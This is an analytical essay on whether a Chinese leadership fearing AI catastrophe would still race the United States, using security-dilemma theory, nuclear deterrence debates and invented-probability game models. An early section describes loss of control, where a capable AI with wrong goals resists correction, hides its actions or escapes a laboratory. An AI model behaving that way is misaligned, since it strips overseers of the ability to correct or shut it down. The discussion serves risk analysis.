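# Why a Chinese leadership that fears AI catastrophe might still race

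## The argument that China would race even if it feared AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and American writers on AI policy often describe them as racing each other. Those who want the United States to develop AI at full speed commonly argue that China will not slow down, so American caution would only give China the lead. But many prominent AI researchers think advanced AI could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, to Chinese people as much as to Americans. A Chinese government that agreed would have a strong reason to slow down, and the dispute is over whether that reason would be enough.

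By late 2026, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Yet Donald Trump was rejecting global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping was calling for cooperation on AI safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

### Loss of control, general intelligence and superintelligence

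*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable, and the paper compares its lead over people to, perhaps, that of people over frogs or fieldmice. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Estimates have since moved earlier, and a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because systems that can do AI research could help build better systems, which could do the research better still. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion and disagree about whether it will happen.

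VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI", short for superintelligence, as Washington's name for what most people call AI. An American statement about superintelligence may therefore be about ordinary military software.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems whose actions cause grave harm. It could happen without anyone intending harm. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this reveals little about why a system behaves as it does. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later, in conditions the trainers did not foresee. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction and hide what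 it was doing. It is still unclear how likely this is. Rendall and his co-authors quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that nobody could be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none.

The important question for relations between states is who would bear the damage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that applies game theory to a ban on superintelligence, treats uncontrolled AI as a "public cost", meaning that it threatens both the country that built it and its rival. For example, a system that escaped from a laboratory in California would also endanger Shanghai.

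### What racing means for a state

A company races by training larger models sooner, testing them less before release and trying to take its competitors' customers. A company that loses the race loses money. Its government can impose the same safety rules on every company in the country.

States have other ways to race, such as paying for power stations and chip factories, excusing their companies from safety rules, spying on foreign laboratories and stopping a rival from buying equipment. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls so that Chinese firms could not use advanced American chips through data centres abroad. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a government programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The stakes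 also differ, because a state that falls behind may fear for its independence. And no higher authority could bind both Washington and Beijing to the same safety rule.

For a state, then, racing means developing AI faster than it would think safe if it had no rival. This is hard to observe, because a government that thinks AI harmless, or that badly wants economic growth, may build very fast with no competitor in mind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing in this sense. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before Washington does. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread. The American case for speed is thus partly a prediction about what China would do, and people make that prediction for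 two quite different reasons.

### The indifference argument and the two-fears argument

According to the indifference argument, the Chinese government cares little about AI catastrophe, so it will sacrifice nothing to avoid one, and if the United States stops, China will pass it.

The two-fears argument grants that Beijing takes the danger seriously and adds that Beijing fears American dominance more. Its steps are these:

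1. China's leaders believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including through loss of control.
2. They believe that an American lead in AI threatens China.
3. They believe that developing AI faster reduces that threat.
4. They cannot trust the United States to hold back if China does.
5. Therefore China races.

People who want the United States to develop AI quickly do not always say whether they think China's leaders are unafraid of AI or would race despite fearing it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the think tank pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap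 to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Wu's plans show that a large Chinese company is in a hurry, but not whether the Chinese government is indifferent to the danger or fears both the danger and falling behind.

Some Chinese commentary supports the premise about trust. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported Chinese experts as saying that Americans on both sides of the question had the same aim, to contain China. On that reading, even an American offer to slow down is part of the competition with China. The Global Times, which published the article, is a tabloid under the Communist Party's official newspaper. It does not speak for Xi, but American politicians gave it material.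 The article cites Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China.

The premise about speed is easier to doubt. If China accelerates, the United States may become alarmed and accelerate too, leaving China no safer than before. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another less safe, so both arm though neither wants to attack. The argument survives this objection only as a claim about what Chinese leaders believe, since they could wrongly believe that speed protects them.

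Racing may lower the risk of American domination while raising the risk of catastrophe, and a government that feared catastrophe enough would slow down even if its rival did not. The argument therefore also has to show that Beijing would consider the added risk of catastrophe worth taking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese planners think a race would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and cut the chance of American domination by 30 points. If they weigh each harm by its probability, they should race unless they consider catastrophe more than six times as bad as domination. Someone who equates catastrophe with human extinction will consider it far worse than that. But governments have not always reasoned that way. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and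 suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

### What evidence of Chinese concern refutes

The indifference argument depends on the claim that Chinese leaders are indifferent to AI's dangers, and by late 2026 that claim was hard to defend. On 19 November Xi told Trump that their countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Days earlier *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, had published a warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, cited in jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), calls this the strongest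 language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

A warning in the Party's own theoretical journal is harder to explain as diplomacy than a remark to a foreign president, although, according to the same post, some may see it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

However, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the American discussion of AI dangers "fear-mongering". A defender of the indifference argument could also make the weaker claim that Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger but give it almost no weight. Official statements cannot rule this out, and budgets and regulations would be better evidence. But the stronger claim, that Beijing has not noticed the danger or does not care, is no longer tenable.

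None of this affects the two-fears argument, which already assumes that China is concerned. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. In December Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". In the same remarks he said he wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. So a senior adviser can worry about AI and still favor speed, apparently without seeing a conflict. But Gao's stated reason was that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, and he did not mention fear of the United States. His remarks therefore support the prediction that China will keep developing AI more strongly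 than they support the two-fears explanation for it.

### Two conclusions from the same premises

Some people conclude from this argument that Chinese concern about AI is irrelevant to American strategy. They reason that if China would race whether or not its leaders feared AI, the United States does not need to find out whether they do, and should plan for China to develop AI as fast as it can.

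Others find grounds for hope in the same premises, under which the Chinese government would rather not run this risk but does so because it does not trust the United States. If Washington is in the same position, each government has a reason to limit AI development provided that the other does, and both could gain from such mutual restraint. Some Chinese commentators reason similarly. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports the view that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks.

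Which inference is sound depends on what kind of state China is. "Security seeker" and "dominance seeker" describe what a state wants from power, while "indifferent racer" and "conditional racer" describe what would make it stop racing, so a single state can be both a security seeker and a conditional racer.

- A security seeker wants no other state to dominate it and would accept not dominating others. Example: a government that would sign a treaty leaving both sides with equally capable AI.
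- A dominance seeker wants superiority for its own sake, even when it is safe without it. Example: a government that speeds up after its only rival has closed its laboratories.
- An indifferent racer races because it gives little weight to AI catastrophe. Example: a government whose leaders think loss of control is science fiction and pay for the largest models they can afford.
- A conditional racer races if its rival races and would hold back if it were sure that the rival did. Example: a government that builds at full speed and offers to stop on the day its inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped.

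An indifferent racer and a conditional racer are difficult to tell apart from outside, because they behave alike in most circumstances.

| What the United States does | China as an indifferent racer | China as a conditional racer |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | Races |
| Promises to hold back, and China cannot check | Races | Races |
| Holds back, and China can check | Races | Holds back |

China's speed is compatible with either column while the United States is also moving fast. People who call Chinese concern irrelevant expect either that the United States will never hold back in a way China can check, or that China would race even if it did. People who hope for mutual restraint work on verification, which lets one state check that another is keeping agreed limits. Verification would not be enough with every state. A dominance seeker might sincerely fear loss of control and still press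 on against a rival that had verifiably stopped, because it wants a lead over that rival.

### Aschenbrenner's argument that a treaty would not hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for the pessimistic view in June 2024. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail* is part of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series that forecast AGI by about 2027. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that even if the Chinese and American governments both understood AI well enough to fear it, they would then also understand the value of a lead. Each would see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

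He estimated the value of a lead by analogy with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thought superintelligent systems doing military research might open a gap of that size within one to three years, or within a few months if the intelligence explosion were fast. He thought the leader could probably even disable the other side's nuclear weapons.

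Aschenbrenner argued that a halt to AI development would be vulnerable to what arms controllers call breakout, a sudden dash by one party past the agreed limits. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because they left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A side that secretly built more would have gained little, since the other could still retaliate. An agreement to hold no warheads at all would be fragile, because a cheat with only a few could overpower everyone else. Aschenbrenner thought an AI halt would be fragile for the same reason. If a lead of months is decisive, whoever secretly restarts first wins everything, and each side knows that the other knows it.

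He therefore wanted the United States to win a secure lead of perhaps two years and use part of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months at a dangerous stage. Once American victory was certain, Washington would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted American safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. A Chinese official would find considerable support in this plan for the premise that an American lead threatens China.

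Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal site Lawfare, argued that the essay's claims that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Rendall and colleagues object that the essay's plan rests on one of two assumptions. Either China would watch the United States approach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it, and would then give way to intimidation, or the United States could disarm China with acceptable losses. They also doubt that an American government with such a lead would use it to improve safety.

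Their criticism concerns the alternative to a treaty. The breakout argument depends on how much a country would gain by cheating, which experts dispute. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. The argument also depends on the cheating country being able to control the AI it builds. Aschenbrenner expected this to be difficult, but when he described the temptation to break out, he included the decisive advantage and left out the risk that the winner would lose control of its own system. The greater Chinese leaders think that risk is, the less they would be tempted to break out in secret.

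## The security dilemma and why AI fits it

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would fail because neither government could risk trusting the other. Political scientists have studied this problem since the early Cold War. John Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950 and blamed the lack of any authority above states, which leaves each to provide for its own safety.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same trap in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he traced it to human fear and sinfulness rather than to the lack of a world government. A government that knows it means no harm finds it hard to imagine that others cannot see this. Butterfield thought this predicament lay behind all wars. Herz disagreed, and the usual counterexample is the Second World War, which Nazi Germany started for conquest.

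Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) turned the idea into a theory of when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. Jervis began by contrasting states with householders, who can bar their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Many of the things a state does for its own safety make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its imports, but any such navy could also seize German colonies and stop German trade. The Germans saw this clearly, while the British often overlooked it.

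A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how a planner reasons in a security dilemma. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only one country built, it would gain an advantage. If both built, Britain would have wasted its money but would still be better off than if Russia had built alone. The memorandum therefore recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

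In Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does, but one that a single surprise could ruin has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People can disagree in this way even if they share a view of what the rival wants.

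### Attack, defence and the four worlds

No rival states share a common government, yet some coexist much more easily than others. Jervis explained the difference with two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own.

The balance between offence and defence affects arms races by determining how much each side must spend to offset the other's forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attacking forces. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other can restore its safety with $50 million, the first can answer with $25 million, and the build-up gradually stops. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the responses are $200 million and then $400 million, and spending keeps growing.

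The balance between attack and defence also affects crises, because a state that expects the first blow to decide the war has a reason to strike first. This expectation can do as much harm when it is false as when it is true. In 1914 most European leaders believed that attack had the advantage, since Bismarck's wars had been quick, with limited losses. They competed hard in armaments, secured allies in advance and felt pressure to move before the enemy did. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage. Jervis argues that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

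The second variable is whether an observer can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If so, a state can make itself safer without alarming its neighbours, and a state preparing to attack reveals its intent. The two variables combine to produce four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell attack from defence | The most dangerous world. Security seekers behave like aggressors and arms races are likely. | The dilemma remains but is milder. A state can often protect itself without endangering others much. |
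| Observers can tell attack from defence | States can show that they are peaceful, but aggression pays and may come later. | The safest world. States can protect themselves openly and spend the rest of their money on other things. |

In the top left world, each state sees the other buying weapons that could be used to attack and believes that an attack would work, so even a government that wants only to be left alone has to prepare to strike. In the top right, a state sees the same ambiguous purchases but can defend against them cheaply. In the bottom left, peaceful states can recognise one another because they don't buy offensive weapons, though they have to watch for a neighbour that starts to. In the bottom right, states can rely on defences such as fortress walls, which everyone can see threaten nobody.

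The top left world matters most for the argument about China. Jervis points out that a state there might gladly give up expansion in return for a guarantee of its safety, but without the guarantee this preference doesn't affect what it does. A conditional racer is in the same position as long as its rival races.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

According to the spiral model, when a state threatens its rival or builds up its strength, the rival arms because it fears an attack. The first state knows its own intentions are peaceful, so it concludes that the rival must be hostile. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty, which implied that any Soviet objection was evidence of aggressive plans. He added that anyone who complained should remember the biblical saying about the guilty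 fleeing when nobody pursues them.

In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious and looks for weakness. Concessions teach it that further demands will succeed, while firmness stops it. British leaders in the 1930s had drawn the spiral model's lesson from the First World War, and Jervis argues that this predisposed them to think Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but Germany was aggressive, and the policy helped it devastate Europe.

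The same policy can succeed under one model and fail under the other because the rival interprets it differently. On 7 October 2022, for example, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) recounts that American officials described these export controls as a limited measure against the Chinese military, while an industry expert said that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. If China is ambitious, the controls slow it down and show it that pressing ahead will bring penalties. If China is frightened, they confirm its fear that the United States means to hold it back, and it invests more in its own chips and AI. Lifting the controls would reassure a frightened China, but it would strengthen China if its aims are ambitious.

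Charles Glaser, an American political scientist who extended Jervis's theory, distinguishes security seekers from dominance seekers, which he calls greedy states. His article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. States that want only security can end up competing without any of them making a mistake, so clearing up misunderstandings would not always end the competition.

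Glaser also allows that both ambition and fear can motivate the same state. Threatening such a state may restrain its ambition but increase its fear, so neither model gives a policy that is clearly right. An American official who suspects Beijing of both motives faces this problem.

### Telling civilian AI from military AI

AI does badly on the second of Jervis's variables because a government can use the same large model, of the kind behind chatbots, in a hospital or an army headquarters. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical,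 so monitoring them would mean prying into a country's military and economic secrets. Miles Brundage, another contributor, doubts that any externally visible signal will be enough on its own to show whether computing power is serving civilian or military ends, though he is more hopeful about combining checks on hardware and software.

This ambiguity differs slightly from the one Jervis had in mind, because a state watching a rival's AI has to ask whether the system is military at all, and then whether the military use is offensive. Kot treats the first question as part of the second.

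Kot's Oxford master's thesis argues that a country's technology looks more threatening the more its government can bend private companies to its purposes, and the more its civilian and military industries share technology, factories and people. When the two industries are closely entangled, an outsider has less reason to trust a civilian label. The technology alone does not explain why Taiwan, which has dominated advanced chipmaking for years, has troubled Washington much less than China's rise in technology has.

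Kot uses this to explain the history of American export controls. From the 1990s, the United States approved sales to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. That policy required officials to tell the two apart. As Xi drew companies and the armed forces closer together in the name of national security, American officials lost confidence that they could. Companies under sanctions can also evade restrictions on individual buyers by reappearing under new names. Washington eventually restricted sales of the most advanced technology to all of China, which Kot considers a major step in the escalation of AI competition.

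The thesis is based on a single case, and Kot acknowledges that this limits how far the theory applies elsewhere. Scholars also have no agreed way to measure how closely a country's civilian and military industries are linked. The theory is harder to apply to why Beijing would race, because the case study explains why Americans fear China, not the reverse.

Some of its evidence can nevertheless be applied to the United States. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial inventions into the armed forces, and American AI companies that once refused military work have increasingly accepted it. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are more deeply intertwined in American defence innovation than in China's, and that Beijing has regarded the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. American companies are more independent of their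 government than Chinese companies are of theirs. But a planner in Beijing who applied Kot's test would have good reason to see a new commercial model from California as a possible military asset.

The Chinese response to ChatGPT is weaker evidence of a security dilemma than it may appear. Kot recounts that after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, Chinese technology companies hurried to build their own versions and spent heavily to catch up. Such a dilemma could produce that reaction, but so could ordinary competition for customers. It would point to a dilemma if officials had backed the effort because they thought an American chatbot endangered China, but the companies' haste does not establish that.

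Domestic interests may also drive the competition on the American side. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers. Such lobbying could start a spiral between governments that initially had little to fear from each other.

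### Measuring a rival's AI and falling behind it

Even a state that knew its rival's AI was built for military use would have trouble judging how capable that AI was. Planes and missiles can be counted, but Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers, and both might then go to war expecting to win.

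Sarah Kreps, in her essay for Kreps and colleagues, considers this uncertainty more dangerous than the technology itself. She expects the risk of miscalculation to be greatest during a long, murky period before AGI arrives, and she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because each side would know its position relative to the other. Brundage objects that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and racing states have strong reasons to hide their capabilities. A fast race in secret would combine the risk of miscalculation with the neglect of safety and security.

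A frightened state has even more reason to worry if a rival's lead might compound. A country that is behind in tanks can build more, but one that starts an intelligence explosion six months late may fall further behind every month, and catching up may cost far more than getting ahead did. Such a country would fear roughly the situation in the hypothetical arms race where each dollar takes two dollars to offset. Jervis observed that when states expect wars to be short and decisive, even a state with a large economy cannot wait for clear evidence of a rival's build-up, because the war would be over before its factories could help. A government that expected an intelligence explosion would feel the same pressure to act early, even without a war.

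A lead in AI that could become decisive makes waiting dangerous, which is the effect Jervis's theory requires. The analogy is imperfect, since Jervis was writing about armies and territory, and a lead in AI research is not an attack.

Fear of being overtaken has also led states to start preventive wars, attacking a rival they expect to become stronger. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear-armed country would bomb another's data centres over activity that looked harmless, but they think the risk would rise sharply if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That complacency would make preventive war less likely, but it would also make governments careless about loss of control. Leaders who stopped being complacent would have more reason to fear both superintelligence and the country that built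 it first.

### Whether AI could threaten a nuclear deterrent

A nuclear-armed state might fear most that coming second would mean losing its deterrent, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues report worries that advanced AI might find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that nothing could penetrate. Either would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail.

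In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that neither is likely. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from present systems to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on AI's capabilities staying modest. He points out that North Korea has a minuscule economy and a population 7% the size of that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion because it only needs to be able to destroy some of an attacker's cities. An AI that made the attacker much richer, or gave it much better drones, would not change that.

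To escape this vulnerability, the attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons before anyone could fire them. It would have to find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried store at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a superintelligent planner would lack the data to estimate its chance of success reliably, and failure, even if unlikely, could mean losing several cities.

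The defender can make the task harder still by adding decoys, choosing its movements at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines detectable anywhere in the oceans, China could move its missile submarines into Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into enemy territory in advance.

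Fearon's guess, as he calls it, is that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because better surveillance and targeting help whoever is shooting at exposed troops, and attackers have to cross open ground. If he is right on both counts, AI belongs in the second of Jervis's worlds, where observers cannot tell civilian from military uses but defence holds the advantage. A Chinese government confident in its deterrent could then let the United States move ahead in AI and wait to see what the Americans did with their lead. Aschenbrenner, who thought the leader could probably disable its rival's nuclear weapons, put AI in the first world.

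Fearon's argument has gaps, and he admits some of them. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or of the people who guard its weapons. He also concedes that the measures states take to restore their deterrents would themselves be dangerous. For example, a missile that is programmed before launch and then cut off from all communication is safe from hacking, but nobody can recall it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people wondering whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

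That comparison is hard to answer, but it gives no reason to think that any particular countermeasure would fail. Fearon names specific obstacles, such as the impossibility of rehearsing the attack, and a cleverer attacker would still face them. His case is strong enough that nobody should expect the country that comes second to lose its deterrent.

It is less certain that Fearon's argument would reassure anyone. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. In 1914 armies acted on the belief that attack had the advantage, though the facts favoured defence. A Chinese leadership that thought its deterrent was in danger would have a reason to race even if Fearon were right.

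### If intentions can never be known

The security dilemma matters for policy only if states can sometimes find a way out of it. John Mearsheimer and other "offensive realists" doubt that they can. They argue that because no state can ever be certain of another's intentions, a prudent state gathers as much power as it can. On this view, it makes little practical difference whether China seeks security or dominance, since it would try to get as far ahead as possible either way.

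Jervis agrees that leaders cannot bind their successors. Even a Chinese government that trusted the current American president would therefore have to think about the next one. But Jervis does not conclude that states must always expect the worst. Inspections can give warning of a change in a rival's intentions, though they cannot guarantee what it will want in ten years. Breaking a large bargain into small steps limits what either side can lose by being wrong. Andrew Kydd has studied how states can build trust through gestures that would require an aggressor to give up too much.

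Kot adds that offensive realism neglects how states respond to each other. A state that seeks superiority may frighten others into working harder against it and end up no safer than before.

A state can hold back without being certain of a rival's intentions if the risk is low enough and it could tolerate the loss from being wrong. The offensive realists' argument is strongest when one mistake would be final. If a lead of a few months in AI brought permanent domination, even a small doubt about American intentions might make China race. China could tolerate considerable doubt if deterrents would survive and a lagging country could catch up.

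### If one side does want dominance

Other critics agree that intentions matter but deny that both sides' intentions are innocent. A security dilemma requires two states that would each settle for being safe. If one wants to dominate the other, the other's fear is justified. Critics who think China seeks dominance argue that calling the rivalry a security dilemma excuses an aggressor, as they say such talk did in the 1930s.

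Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". Chinese officials could find these statements threatening without misreading them.

But a state that talks of dominance may still be seeking security. When attack seems to have the advantage, equality does not feel safe, so even a state that wants security may aim for superiority. Historians have long asked whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a position it was losing. Jervis considers the question partly misleading, because German leaders saw war as the best way to do both. Similarly, racing for a lead in AI is poor evidence of whether China or the United States wants dominance or security.

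The objection that the United States seeks dominance weakens the hope for mutual restraint more than it weakens the two-fears argument. If the United States did seek dominance, Beijing's fear would be better founded and China would have more reason to race. Mutual restraint would be harder to achieve, because each government has to be willing to accept being safe but not ahead.

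## When fear of catastrophe stops a race and when it does not

A government that fears AI can stop its own laboratories but not its rival's. If China held back while the United States raced, it would remove only the danger from its own work and lose all the protection of keeping up. A frightened government may therefore see little point in stopping alone.

If the United States also held back, Chinese laboratories would be the main remaining source of danger, and slowing them would remove most of it. A Chinese government that fears catastrophe may therefore stop if the United States holds back, but race, with no less fear, if it does not.

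### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose Chinese planners make these estimates:

| | Chance of AI catastrophe | Chance that the US dominates China |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 15% | 40% |
| Only the US races | 12% | 80% |
| Only China races | 12% | 10% |
| Neither races | 2% | 40% |

The estimated chance of domination is 40% whether both countries race or neither does, because their relative position stays about the same in either case.

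C is the harm of a catastrophe, and D is the harm of American domination. As before, the planners multiply each harm by its probability and choose the option with the smaller total.

When the United States races, China's expected loss is 0.15C + 0.40D if it races too and 0.12C + 0.80D if it holds back, where C is the loss from catastrophe and D is the loss from domination. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by 40, so it is the better choice for China unless C is more than about 13 times D (40 ÷ 3).

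If the United States holds back, China's expected loss is 0.12C + 0.10D if it races and 0.02C + 0.40D if it also holds back. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by 30, so holding back is better for China if it considers catastrophe more than three times as bad as domination (C > 3D).

China's behaviour therefore depends on how the two harms compare:

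- If C is below 3D, China races whatever the United States does.
- If C is between 3D and about 13D, China races if the United States races and holds back if the United States holds back. It is a conditional racer.
- If C is above about 13D, China holds back even if it has to do so alone.

Planners who thought a catastrophe ten times as bad as American domination would be very afraid of AI, but they would still race if America did. A government that thought a catastrophe twice as bad as domination would also have some fear of AI, but with these probabilities no American promise would stop it from racing.

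### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theorists classify such situations by how each side ranks four outcomes: racing while the rival holds back (temptation), holding back while the rival races (being exploited), mutual restraint, and a mutual race. The table gives China's expected harm in each, with D set at 100.

| Outcome for China | C = 2D | C = 6D | C = 20D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 34 | 82 | 250 |
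| Mutual restraint | 44 | 52 | 80 |
| Mutual race | 70 | 130 | 340 |
| Being exploited | 104 | 152 | 320 |

When C is 2D, China's favorite outcome is to race while the United States holds back. Mutual restraint comes second, a mutual race third, and holding back while the United States races last. If the United States ranks its own outcomes in the same order, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

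When C is 6D, each side does better under mutual restraint than by racing while the other holds back. Each side also prefers a mutual race to holding back alone, so it wants to match the other's choice. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both mutual restraint and a mutual race are stable, because neither side gains by being the only one to change.

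When C is 20D, being exploited is less bad than a mutual race, and China holds back in every case.

Fear of catastrophe stops a race only if both governments are afraid. Suppose China is at 6D and the United States at 2D. The United States races regardless of what China does, and China races in response despite its greater fear. The same happens if the countries are reversed.

In a trust game, a government that fears catastrophe more also needs less assurance that its rival will hold back. When C is 4D, China should hold back if it thinks the United States is more than 74% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 42% at 6D and 4% at 12D. A conditional racer that is frightened enough may therefore stop even if it is unsure that its rival will.

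### A model of a superintelligence moratorium

Roussel and colleagues generalized this calculation to find out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. If a racing state gets to superintelligence first, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A pausing state runs no such risk but moves more slowly. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster.

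The model has four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (W) is how much worse it is to come second than first when no catastrophe happens. It runs from 0, for no difference, to 1, for winner takes all.
- Uncertainty (σ) is how much luck matters to who wins. The authors describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins.
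- The cost of catastrophe is K here, to keep it apart from C above. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −K.

Depending on these values, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds".

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe. |
| Subversion | The side ahead pauses, and the side behind races to overtake it. |
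| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause. |

The model gives two thresholds for the side that is behind. It pauses in return for the other's pause if

K ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and it pauses even though the other races if

K ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

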